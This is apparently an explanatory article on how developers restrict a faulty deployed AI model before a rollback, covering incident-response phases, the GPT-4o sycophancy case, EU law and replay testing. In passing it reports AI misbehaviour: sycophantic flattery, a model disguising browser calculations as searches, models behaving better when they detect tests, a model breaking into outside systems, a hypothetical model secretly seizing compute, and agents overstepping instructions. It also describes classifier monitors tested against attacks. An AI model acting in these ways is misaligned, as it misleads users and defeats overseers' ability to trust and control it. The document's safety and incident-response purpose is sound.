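# Interim restrictions on a deployed AI model before a rollback: how they are tested and what they do to users

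## What can be restricted, and how a restriction differs from a rollback

An interim restriction is a temporary limit that a developer places on access to a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) model, or on its features or behaviour, while preparing a lasting correction. Developers use such limits when a model gives harmful or degraded answers, or when people find a way to misuse it. For example, a chatbot's developer may block one kind of request for a few days while engineers repair the model. The limit takes effect quickly, but it also affects people whose requests were harmless, and it can break software that other companies have built on the model.

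Interim restrictions resemble a practice in computer security, where teams contain an intrusion before they finish repairing the damage. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) adapted that practice to large AI models in *Deployment corrections*, which lays out a four-phase process from preparation to follow-up. They argue that testing before release will always miss some dangers. Some appear only when the model meets real users and other systems, and others appear later, when outsiders find new ways to extend a released model, for example by connecting it to external tools.

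### The layers of a deployed model

The trained model is only one part of the service that users reach through a chat window or a programming interface (API). Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that turn an input into an output. The service also includes the system prompt, the settings for sampling and effort, the safety classifiers, the tools, the routing between servers and models, and the rules on who may use the service. A developer can change most of these without changing the weights, and how quickly the developer can respond to a problem depends largely on which part they change.

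New weights take longest because they require training and then testing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), engineers updating ChatGPT test many small training changes separately, combine them into one updated model, and put that model through automated evaluations, expert spot checks, safety tests and a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI had released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year. Restoring an older set of weights is much quicker because it requires no training. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to do it in April 2025.

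The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions, placed before the user's messages. Because it is ordinary text, a developer can rewrite it in hours. In the same April 2025 incident, OpenAI changed the prompt late on Sunday night and began returning to the older weights only on Monday. In October 2024, Anthropic published a plan to use prompt changes in the same way, on the running page for its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). If it could not immediately patch a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards), it would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety constraints.

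Sampling settings control how the model picks its words. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and then draws one at random. Under "top-p" sampling, it draws only from the most probable tokens, up to the point where their probabilities add up to a threshold. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical thresholds. An effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends the model an effort level with each request, so changing the default means sending a different value. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default on 4 March 2026 and restored it on 7 April. It took five weeks to decide on the reversal, but Anthropic doesn't say how long the switch itself took.

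Safety classifiers are smaller models that flag requests or outputs so that the system can block or reroute them. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, some classifiers work in real time and update a score with each new token of the answer. Others work afterward, when a model that needs little compute scans the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. The developer can tighten a classifier quickly by lowering the score at which it blocks, which means changing one number, or more slowly by retraining it on newly discovered attacks, which takes fresh examples and a round of validation.

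Tools are external functions that a model can call, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Switching one off limits the actions the model can take without changing how it converses. Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles a request, so a developer can use it to send requests on sensitive topics to a weaker model. A routing change may be simple to write but slow to roll out. Anthropic began deploying a corrected routing rule on 4 September 2025 and finished on 16 September for its own platform and Google Cloud, and on 18 September for Amazon's cloud service.

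User access is the outermost layer, and disabling a single account is about the simplest step available. This works less well for people who reach the model through a customer's application. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer can readily identify its own paying customers but may struggle to identify the users of applications those customers build.

### Containment, correction and rollback

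Containment stops an incident from doing more harm without necessarily removing its cause, while correction removes the cause. An interim restriction is containment that the developer means to lift once a correction is ready. A rollback returns a deployed system, or part of it, to an earlier version, and it counts as a correction if the earlier version lacks the fault.

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the difference with a user who is designing a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Disabling the account contains the incident, unless the user has already circulated the design. Even then the developer can contain further cases by limiting access to a list of approved customers. Removing the cause means changing the model so that it no longer produces such help, and then testing that the repair works and has not introduced new faults. (The paper's title uses "corrections" more loosely.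 Most of the measures that it lists are containment, and only a few, such as training a dangerous capability out of the model, aim at the cause.)

A side effect is a new failure or loss that a restriction causes for users. For example, shortening the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, breaks any application that sends prompts longer than the new limit, even if the application is harmless.

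The same kind of change can be a restriction in one incident and a correction in another. When OpenAI rewrote its system prompt on that Sunday night, the training of the new weights had caused the problem, and the added instructions only reduced its effect. On 20 April 2026, Anthropic removed a line from Claude Code's system prompt that had told the model to keep its replies short. This was a rollback, although no weights changed, because the line itself had made the model worse at programming.

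Rollbacks can therefore happen at several layers. OpenAI rolled back model weights, while the two Claude Code reversals changed a default setting and a line of a prompt. On 2 September 2025 Anthropic rolled back a server configuration that had occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and in the same month it rolled back some sampling code. The layer matters because returning to an older model fixes only faults in the model itself. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the Claude Code faults left the weights unchanged, and the prompt line harmed both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, so switching back to the older model would not have removed the problem.

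A rollback does not complete the repair either. Users of GPT‑4o got the older version back, but OpenAI still had to change how it made new ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists changes to training techniques and system prompts as further steps.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy distinguished restricting a model from replacing it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant text in its December 2025 version. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic could first adopt "interim measures", provided that they gave the same level of assurance as the missing safeguards and were faster or simpler to put in place. Its examples were blocking responses, using a less capable model for a particular subject, and making automated monitoring more sensitive. If such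 measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with one below the danger threshold. The policy applied these steps to dangerous capabilities and did not address ordinary misbehaviour such as flattery or bad code. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, superseded it in February 2026.

### Five kinds of restriction

O'Brien and colleagues sort the available measures into five categories. User-based restrictions limit who can use the model. A developer can block the internet addresses of known abusers, or shut out everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. Access frequency limits cap how much the model can be used, for example by number of prompts per hour. Capability or feature restrictions reduce what the model can do for those who still have access, such as by filtering out any output that looks like malicious software. Use-case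 restrictions exclude whole applications, such as self-driving cars, where a failure could kill people. Shutdown takes the model off the market, and in the extreme case the developer destroys the model and everything associated with it.

These categories group measures by purpose, so they don't correspond to the layers. The paper places limits on tools under use cases and limits on a model's autonomy under capabilities, though a developer might impose both by disconnecting the same function. Its table has no entry for a rewritten system prompt, which was OpenAI's first step in 2025. The paper also allows measures to be combined. In one of its invented scenarios, a company finds that automated agents built on its model are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores a lower hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and keeps it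 for several months while it identifies the attackers.

Interim restrictions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models whose weights anyone can download, such as Llama 2, because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" once other people run their own copies. The same is true if the weights are stolen. The developer has partial control when a business partner hosts the model on its own servers, and the paper recommends contracts that require such partners to apply the developer's restrictions.

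### False positives and false negatives

Any restriction that sorts requests will sort some wrongly. A false positive is a harmless request that the restriction blocks or reroutes, and a false negative is a harmful request that it lets through. As an invented example, suppose a filter screens 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
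| Harmless requests | 198 (false positives) | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

This filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and blocks only 2% of the harmless ones. But 198 of the 288 blocked requests, or 69%, are harmless, because harmless requests are far more common. A developer can therefore correctly report a false-positive rate of 2% while a user correctly finds that most blocks are mistakes. Making the filter sensitive enough to catch 98% of the harmful requests, while blocking 5% of the harmless ones, reduces false negatives from 10 to 2 but raises false positives from 198 to 495. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request can do.

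O'Brien and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the alarms that trigger a restriction. If the threshold is too low, staff learn to ignore alerts, or an automatic system withdraws a model for no reason. If it is too high, a dangerous model stays in service. They recommend a low threshold for mild measures such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown, but give no error rates for either threshold.

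### Why a rollback may be slow or impossible

If an earlier version is sound, returning to it quickly would make most interim restrictions unnecessary. Hardware is one of several things that can prevent a quick return. Anthropic's models are too large for a single chip and run across tens or more, on three hardware platforms, and the company has to validate any infrastructure change on all three. An older version needs enough of these machines to carry the full traffic, so during the changeover the developer must either run two versions side by side or serve fewer people. The public record does not make clear how much this matters in practice. OpenAI said its rollback took 24 hours because it had to manage stability and avoid new problems across the deployment, and did not mention a shortage of capacity.

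Applications that depend on a model are another obstacle to rolling it back. Companies build products around the newest model's abilities, and an older model may accept less text or lack a function that the product calls. O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to grow as more customers put models to more sensitive uses. They contrast it with the early withdrawals of Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's science model Galactica after three days, when few outside products relied on either. For customers whose service must not stop, they recommend agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, conventional software or human staff.

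The earlier version may have the same fault. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this in their shutdown category, where a developer may have to withdraw previous versions along with the current one. In another of their scenarios, a model secretly takes over computing power meant for other users' requests, and the company refuses to bring back any older model until it has checked whether that model could do the same. Older code can also have defects. The sampling code that Anthropic rolled back in September 2025 had replaced a version with a known precision problem, which engineers had worked around since December 2024.

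A developer cannot roll back a product that is the first of its kind, because no earlier version exists. A rollback also doesn't help if outsiders discover a new attack that works on every model the company has released. The developer then has to rely on restrictions until it can build a defence.

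## The order of containment and correction in incident response

Guidance on incident response puts containment before correction because a team can usually limit a fault sooner than it can explain it. It calls for careful testing of the correction but much less testing of the containment. A model's developer therefore has to decide how much to check before restricting the model, and what to record before changing anything.

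### The sequence in computer security

Much of the guidance on AI incident response borrows its phases from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's 2012 *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

Containment is the first step of the third phase and, in NIST's words, "provides time for developing a tailored remediation strategy". Eradication then removes what the attacker left behind, such as malware, and closes the weaknesses that let the attacker in. During recovery, administrators restore normal service and confirm that it works. Restoring a system from a clean backup, the step most like a model rollback, is part of recovery, so it comes last.

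Before containing or correcting the incident, the team does a short analysis to establish which systems it affects, who or what started it, and how it is unfolding, and leaves deeper study for later.

NIST lists six criteria for choosing a containment measure: the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of the service, the time and resources required, how completely the measure works, and how long it will last. Its examples of duration are an emergency workaround removed after four hours and a temporary one removed after two weeks. Containment can also cause damage. A compromised computer may run a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine. If staff disconnect the computer, the contacts fail, and the program may respond by overwriting the hard drive.

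NIST replaced the guide in April 2025 with *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). According to the new version, incidents were relatively rare in 2012 and teams usually finished with one in a day or two, but recovery now often takes weeks or months. The new version drops most of the detailed instructions, which had become impossible to keep current, and arranges the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself.

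Containment still precedes eradication in the 2025 version, but recovery can begin while the response is under way. An AI developer could therefore prepare the older model while a restriction limits the newer one. Nelson and colleagues recommend that teams check backups for faults before using them and check restored systems before returning them to service. Their recommendations on containment include no comparable check. For containment, they suggest preparing criteria and procedures, automating some actions, and letting staff choose others.

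Engineers who run large online services follow a rule of thumb that they should mitigate a problem first and diagnose it afterwards. If errors surge just after a new release, the engineer on duty withdraws the release or moves traffic to healthy servers, then looks for the defect once users have a working service again. With ordinary software, a rollback is often the mitigation because it can take minutes and doesn't require knowing what went wrong. When a rollback takes a day, as it did for GPT-4o, the developer needs a faster measure first.

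### Guidance written for AI

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, covers the subject in item MANAGE 2.4. O'Brien and colleagues quote its companion playbook on how developers can "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" systems whose results are inconsistent with their intended use. The phrase does not rank these three options.

Other guidance does give an order. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies that draws on both NIST documents, makes containment a separate phase before eradication and recovery. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, lists the same five phases in the summary of its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025).

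The Coalition is less consistent about where a rollback belongs. Its summary lists returning to a prior model under containment, next to disabling tools and tightening content filters, but its detailed table lists rolling back to a secure version under eradication. Both placements make sense, because returning to a sound version contains the harm and also corrects the fault by removing it from service. However, a rollback can be the first step only if the developer keeps an older model ready to run.

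The Coalition for Secure AI also matches containment to the type of system. For a plain language model, it suggests stricter checks on inputs, content filters and a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. For a model that remembers past sessions, the team resets the memory and purges the conversation history. If the model looks up documents before answering, the team quarantines the suspect source. If the model acts through tools, the team disables them.

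Most of the tests in this framework concern the repair. Under eradication, the Coalition lists attempts to reproduce the attack and exercises in which staff play the attacker, and it tells teams to test thoroughly before returning to production. Under containment, it asks teams to consider the effect on the business and document their actions. It also recommends regular drills in which staff practise containment procedures and measure their response times. These drills can show that a switch works and that someone has the authority to use it, but not how a particular filter will affect future users.

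Containment can also be too broad. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that organisations often cannot see why an AI system made a decision, so they may not understand how far an incident reaches and may suspend the whole system unnecessarily. It proposes better monitoring of the running system so that staff can isolate only the faulty component.

### The four phases of O'Brien and colleagues

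O'Brien and colleagues propose a four-phase process for AI developers: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The developer makes most of the decisions about containment during preparation, when it works out what could go wrong, sets a trigger for each danger, and writes a plan that names who may act. In one of the paper's examples, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a pathogen. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the current model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous generation until it has fixed the problem.

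Some triggers should work automatically, because a person would react too late. For example, instructions for making a pathogen must be blocked before the user receives them. Other decisions need human judgement, especially when the plan did not foresee the fault. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers consider spreading the authority to act, and cite Toyota's Andon cord, which let any worker on the production line stop the line.

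During monitoring, the developer draws on repeated evaluations, live traffic, user reports and the news. Analysts separate real incidents from false alarms and escalate the serious ones. The execution phase begins once they have confirmed an incident. The developer alerts government agencies and other companies where necessary, judges the severity, contains the incident and then works on the cause. The paper's testing requirements apply to the repair, both during execution and in the final phase, when outside auditors should ideally help validate the model before it returns to full service.

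Preparation also includes arrangements with customers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend writing fallback plans into contracts or terms of use, and adding a clause that protects the developer when it imposes a restriction. A contract that guarantees a minimum level of service should make an exception for emergencies, because otherwise the developer could restore a dangerous model too soon in order to meet the guarantee. The developer should also settle refunds in advance and sort its customers into tiers, so that it can contact a mental-health service before a casual subscriber.

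These agreements reduce the harm a hasty restriction can do. If a hospital already has a tested fallback, cutting off its access by mistake does less damage, and the developer can act with less delay. For some tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, the paper notes that a fallback is a poor substitute for keeping AI out altogether.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o incident

OpenAI followed the same order when it responded to sycophancy in GPT-4o in April 2025, applying a quick restriction before a slower rollback. It had released the update to ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI.

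The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

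OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline evaluations, which put fixed sets of questions to the model, generally looked good. But none of those in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related subjects such as emotional reliance. The small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The measures in such tests included thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped distort the training, so a more flattering model could be expected to score well. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

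OpenAI then monitored early use and user feedback for two days. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt. On Monday it began the full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI made both changes before it fully understood the cause, which it was still investigating when it published its longer account on 2 May.

OpenAI says that it made the prompt change to reduce much of the negative impact quickly, but doesn't report what it checked beforehand, how far sycophancy fell, or whether the new instructions made other answers worse. The launch process had no sycophancy evaluation, so the company may have had no ready way to measure the effect, though staff may still have compared answers by hand.

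After the incident, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and would treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give direct feedback. An evaluation built for the next launch could also test an emergency prompt change, by giving the same model the same questions with the old prompt and with the new one.

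### When to restrict first and when to test first

Suppose a faulty model does 100 units of harm an hour and the developer can complete a rollback at hour 24. A restriction could go live at hour 1 and remove 70% of the harm, but its side effects would do users 10 units of harm an hour. Total harm would fall from 100 units an hour to 40, made up of 30 from the fault and 10 from the side effects. Each hour that testing delays the restriction would therefore add 60 units of harm.

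| | Before the restriction | With the restriction | Total by hour 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 24 × 100 = 2,400 | none | 2,400 |
| Restriction live at hour 1 | 1 × 100 = 100 | 23 × 40 = 920 | 1,020 |
| Restriction live at hour 2, after an hour's test | 2 × 100 = 200 | 22 × 40 = 880 | 1,080 |

The restriction saves 1,380 units if it goes live at once, and each hour of testing costs 60. The test is worth that price only if it prevents a larger expected loss. Let *p* be the chance that the restriction is faulty, *q* the chance that the test would catch the fault, and *L* the extra loss from finding the fault after release instead of before. An hour's test then pays when

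*p* × *q* × *L* > 60.

A short addition to the system prompt might have a 5% chance of a serious fault. If a test would catch half of such faults, and a fault that gets through would cause a loss of 1,000 units, testing first would save an expected 0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 25 units, so the developer should restrict first. A broad new filter in front of customers' applications might have a 20% chance of a serious fault, and a test might have an 80% chance of catching it. With the same loss, testing first would save an expected 160 units, so the developer should test first.

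The loss depends on how quickly the developer can notice and undo a mistake. If close monitoring reduced the filter's possible loss from 1,000 units to 300, the expected saving from the test would fall to 48, and immediate release would be better. A canary release, which applies a change to a small share of traffic first, also lowers the loss.

A ten-minute test adds only 10 units, so it would be worth running even on the prompt addition, where it would avoid 25 if it caught as many faults as the longer test. A developer can get closer to that speed by preparing a replay test, with recorded requests and a way of scoring the answers, before an incident.

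Some restrictions aren't worth imposing. If this restriction still harms users by 10 units an hour and removes 70% of the harm from the model, it helps only when the model does more than about 14 units of harm an hour. A fault that produces mildly annoying answers might fall below that level, in which case the developer should wait for the rollback.

The example assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate and that blocking a customer and harming a user can be measured on the same scale. A developer will rarely know *p* or *q* in the first hour, although records of earlier changes would give it a starting point. The example is a poor guide to irreversible harm. If a model is helping someone build a weapon, an hour's delay may do more harm than any side effect of a restriction, and the developer should restrict the model immediately.

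The example also counts harm only from when the developer recognises the fault. At 100 units an hour, two days of undetected harm would add 4,800 units, more than four times the total with a prompt restriction. In an incident like GPT-4o's, earlier detection could therefore prevent far more harm than skipping an hour's test.

### Preserving evidence

This calculation includes five of NIST's six criteria in some form: damage, availability, the time a measure takes, its effectiveness and its duration. It leaves out the sixth, the need to preserve evidence. A quick change can destroy evidence of what caused a fault, and without that evidence the developer may repair the wrong thing.

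In 2012, NIST advised taking a snapshot of a system as soon as anyone suspected an incident, before staff altered it by accident. The Coalition for Secure AI applies this advice to AI systems and asks for forensic copies before containment. These include the model's weights and the state of any vector database, which the system searches for passages related to a user's question.

How hard it is to preserve evidence depends on the layer the developer wants to change. Ordinary use doesn't alter a model's weights, so the developer can keep a copy and take the model out of service. The developer can save the old system prompt as a text file. Memory and stored conversations are harder to preserve, because the quickest way to contain a fault there is often to delete the data. Following the Coalition's advice to purge conversation history could erase the only record of how an attacker planted a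 false instruction, unless the team copies the history first.

Investigators may also fail to reconstruct an incident later, because running the same request again may not reproduce the fault. The Coalition therefore advises keeping the original output, the system prompt, the user's prompt and the settings. If the model used outside tools, investigators need the tools' logs too. These records take up storage and often contain private information, so a developer has to decide which ones to keep when designing the system.

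A restriction also affects the evidence collected afterward. After OpenAI changed its prompt on the Sunday night, new complaints about GPT-4o reflected both the faulty weights and the added instructions. If the developer records the model and prompt versions with every answer, engineers can compare complaints from before and after the change.

Investigators sometimes learn more by leaving a fault in place. Nelson and colleagues describe a trade-off between recovering quickly and taking time to watch an attacker or investigate more thoroughly. A team can redirect the attacker to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and study their actions there. But the delay may give the attacker time to break into other systems, so Nelson and colleagues advise consulting lawyers first.

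A partial restriction can preserve some evidence while protecting most users. In O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenario of a model that secretly takes over computing power, the company's system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers when customers mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. About 15% of the essential customers' requests still receive unrelated answers. Staff notice that these answers all concern biology and confirm with a few of the customers that they had sent no such requests. The team then shuts the model down. The crucial evidence came from faulty answers to the customers who most needed a reliable service.

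### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule on the same conflict. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, a category that includes software for screening job applicants, to report serious incidents to the authorities. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the text, defines an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

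After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page. The provider must also inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the provision does not require it to wait for permission. This rule covers changes made as part of an investigation, and it is somewhat unclear whether it also covers an emergency restriction meant only to stop harm. A cautious provider would save a copy of the system and notify the authority before making either kind of change.

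Most restrictions take less time to impose than the reporting deadlines allow. The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the deadlines as 15 days in general, 10 days if the incident may have caused a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately make the system comply, or withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Disabling a system is containment, so a provider can meet the immediate duty before it finishes a repair.

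The reporting article comes into force on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for those systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

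A general-purpose model such as GPT-4o is not automatically a high-risk system. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its obligations or, where an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. The Commission can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's original timetable, this power applies from 2 August 2026.

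## Testing a restriction on recorded traffic and past incidents

A developer that has saved the requests behind an incident can use them to test a restriction before it reaches users. In a replay test, the developer reruns recorded requests or rebuilt incidents with the restriction in place. The developer then compares the results with those of the unrestricted model to find out how much of the harm the restriction stops and which harmless tasks it breaks.

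### Choosing the cases

The test starts with requests that led to faulty answers. For each one, the developer needs the whole conversation up to the faulty answer and the other records saved from the incident, because the last message alone may not reproduce the fault.

The developer then adds close variants, such as the same request reworded, translated or moved to another subject, because otherwise a filter that only matches the wording of the original complaints would pass the test. The people who design the restriction shouldn't see all the variants. Anthropic followed this rule with auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a classifier approves or blocks the assistant's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the safety company Apollo Research gave Anthropic one set of attacks to learn from, then retested the classifier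 on a second set that Anthropic never saw. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed. It also missed about 2% of those it had previously caught, which is why old cases should stay in the test after each fix.

The harmless requests should be a random sample of recent traffic. Engineers choosing examples by hand to test an emergency instruction against flattery, like the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o, might think of business plans and bad poems. A large enough random sample would also include messages from people seeking comfort after a death, whom a blunter model could serve badly.

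Random samples are also better for estimating how often something will happen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed a random sample of past ChatGPT conversations with newer OpenAI models to predict how often those models would misbehave after release. For types of banned content whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample gave the right direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for difficult prompts chosen because they had caused failures before.

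Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. A model that behaves better when it detects a test could make an ineffective restriction look effective. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

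Much of this material can be prepared before an incident. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, drawn from core tasks and earlier failures, to rerun whenever the model or its prompts change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) suggests 50 to 200 cases, few enough to run on every change. Ordinary tasks belong in the set because a prompt change can make the model worse at them. When Commey added generic rules to the prompts of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, the answers that passed a check on content and citations fell from 26 out of 30 to 9.

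### Running and scoring the replay

The developer first runs the cases without the restriction. If the fault doesn't reappear, the replay lacks some condition that caused it, and a fault-free run with the restriction wouldn't show that the restriction works.

Williams and colleagues ran into this problem with "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The replayed and real rates should have matched, so any gap had to come from the replay system. That gap explained most of the largest errors, and without it no prediction would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Replaying a model's own conversations would also work as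 a control when testing a restriction.

Each case then needs several runs with the restriction and several without, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Anthropic saw this when it studied incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations in September 2026. One research model had broken into outside systems and stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record, it continued the attack in most runs. A single replay might have shown either outcome.

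The developer should fix the scoring rules beforehand. Programs can check some answers automatically, while people or another model grade the rest, ideally without being told which answers came from the restricted version. The wording of an answer will usually change, so graders look for new errors, weaker refusals or leaked information rather than differences in wording. Correctness alone may be too narrow a standard. *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, da Silva and Nikanjam, 2025) compares code-writing models on whether their code works, how good its quality is and how fast it runs. By that standard, a restriction does some damage if the model's programs are still correct but run slowly.

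Suppose the developer runs 40 incident cases five times each. The unrestricted model causes harm in 150 of the 200 runs, and the restricted model in 30, so the restriction stopped 80% of the harm. The 50 runs in which the unrestricted model caused no harm don't count toward the 80%, since there was nothing to stop.

### Paired comparison and negative flips

The developer counts the harmless tasks that a restriction breaks by comparing the model's results on each task with and without the restriction. A task that worked before a change and fails after it is a negative flip, which *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined for updates to image classifiers. In an invented example, a developer runs 1,000 harmless tasks with and without a new line in the system prompt.

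| | Works with the new line | Fails with the new line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked before | 880 | 40 (negative flips) | 920 |
| Failed before | 35 (positive flips) | 45 | 80 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

Overall success falls only from 92.0% to 91.5%, but 40 tasks that used to work now fail. The negative flip rate is 4.0% if the developer divides by all tasks, as the 2020 paper does. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by only the tasks that worked before, which gives 4.3%. A developer who publishes a rate should therefore state the denominator.

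Some of these flips are noise. Random variation between runs produces about as many positive flips as negative ones, so a lopsided count is evidence of a real effect. McNemar's test, a standard way to check this, uses only the cases whose outcome changed. A split of 40 to 35 is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Even with a nearly even split, the new line may have broken one kind of task while fixing another, which a single run of each task can't reveal.

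Repeated runs can separate real changes in a model's performance from noise. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) put 2,000 multiple-choice questions to two versions of Llama, a small open model, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Cacioli also tried the usual shortcut of taking one answer per question from each version with the randomness switched off. This missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, and 83 of the 329 changes it flagged were noise. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would have been enough for fairly high reliability, though free-form answers may well need more.

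Grouping related tasks also helps. *CASPER* (2026) tests language-model software on "slices", or groups of similar cases, because one changed answer may mean little and an overall average can hide a serious loss. If 30 of the 40 negative flips in the table were questions about medicines, the developer would know that the new line had mainly harmed answers on that subject.

Studies of full model updates suggest that negative flips are common. *MUSCLE* (2024) found rates above 60% on some tasks, with more flips when the new model was only slightly better than the old one. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as a model's low confidence in its answer, that could predict which tasks the new model would start to fail. The best sign varied with the type of task and the pair of models, so no single sign can replace running the tasks. Because these results come from replacing one small open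 model with another, they are more relevant to a restriction that sends requests to a fallback model than to a filter in front of the existing model.

Anthropic has published a paired comparison of auto mode's classifier with 1,053 paid testers. The study replaced one of each tester's permission prompts with a clearly dangerous command and checked whether the classifier would block the same command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands and the classifier stopped 937. In 800 cases only the classifier stopped the command, and in 6 only the tester did, a split far too uneven to be chance. The testers were working in a staged environment, though, and might have been more careful with their own files.

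### What a clean result proves

A restriction that stops the harm in every incident case may still miss some cases in use. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in 60 independent cases is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 4.9%. If the restriction misses none of the 60, the developer can say with 95% confidence only that it misses less than about 5% of such cases. For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same upper limit.

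| Independent cases, none missed | Highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation is valid only if the cases are independent. Sixty rewordings of one complaint are closer to a single case, because a filter that catches one will probably catch the rest. Running 12 incidents five times each measures each incident more precisely, but the developer has still tested only 12 incidents, not 60, and in the worst case the limit is 22%.

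Recorded incidents are usually much scarcer than harmless actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. A standard calculation gives 95% ranges of about 0.3% to 0.5% for the first figure and 9% to 30% for the second, so Anthropic could estimate the inconvenience to users much more precisely than the remaining danger.

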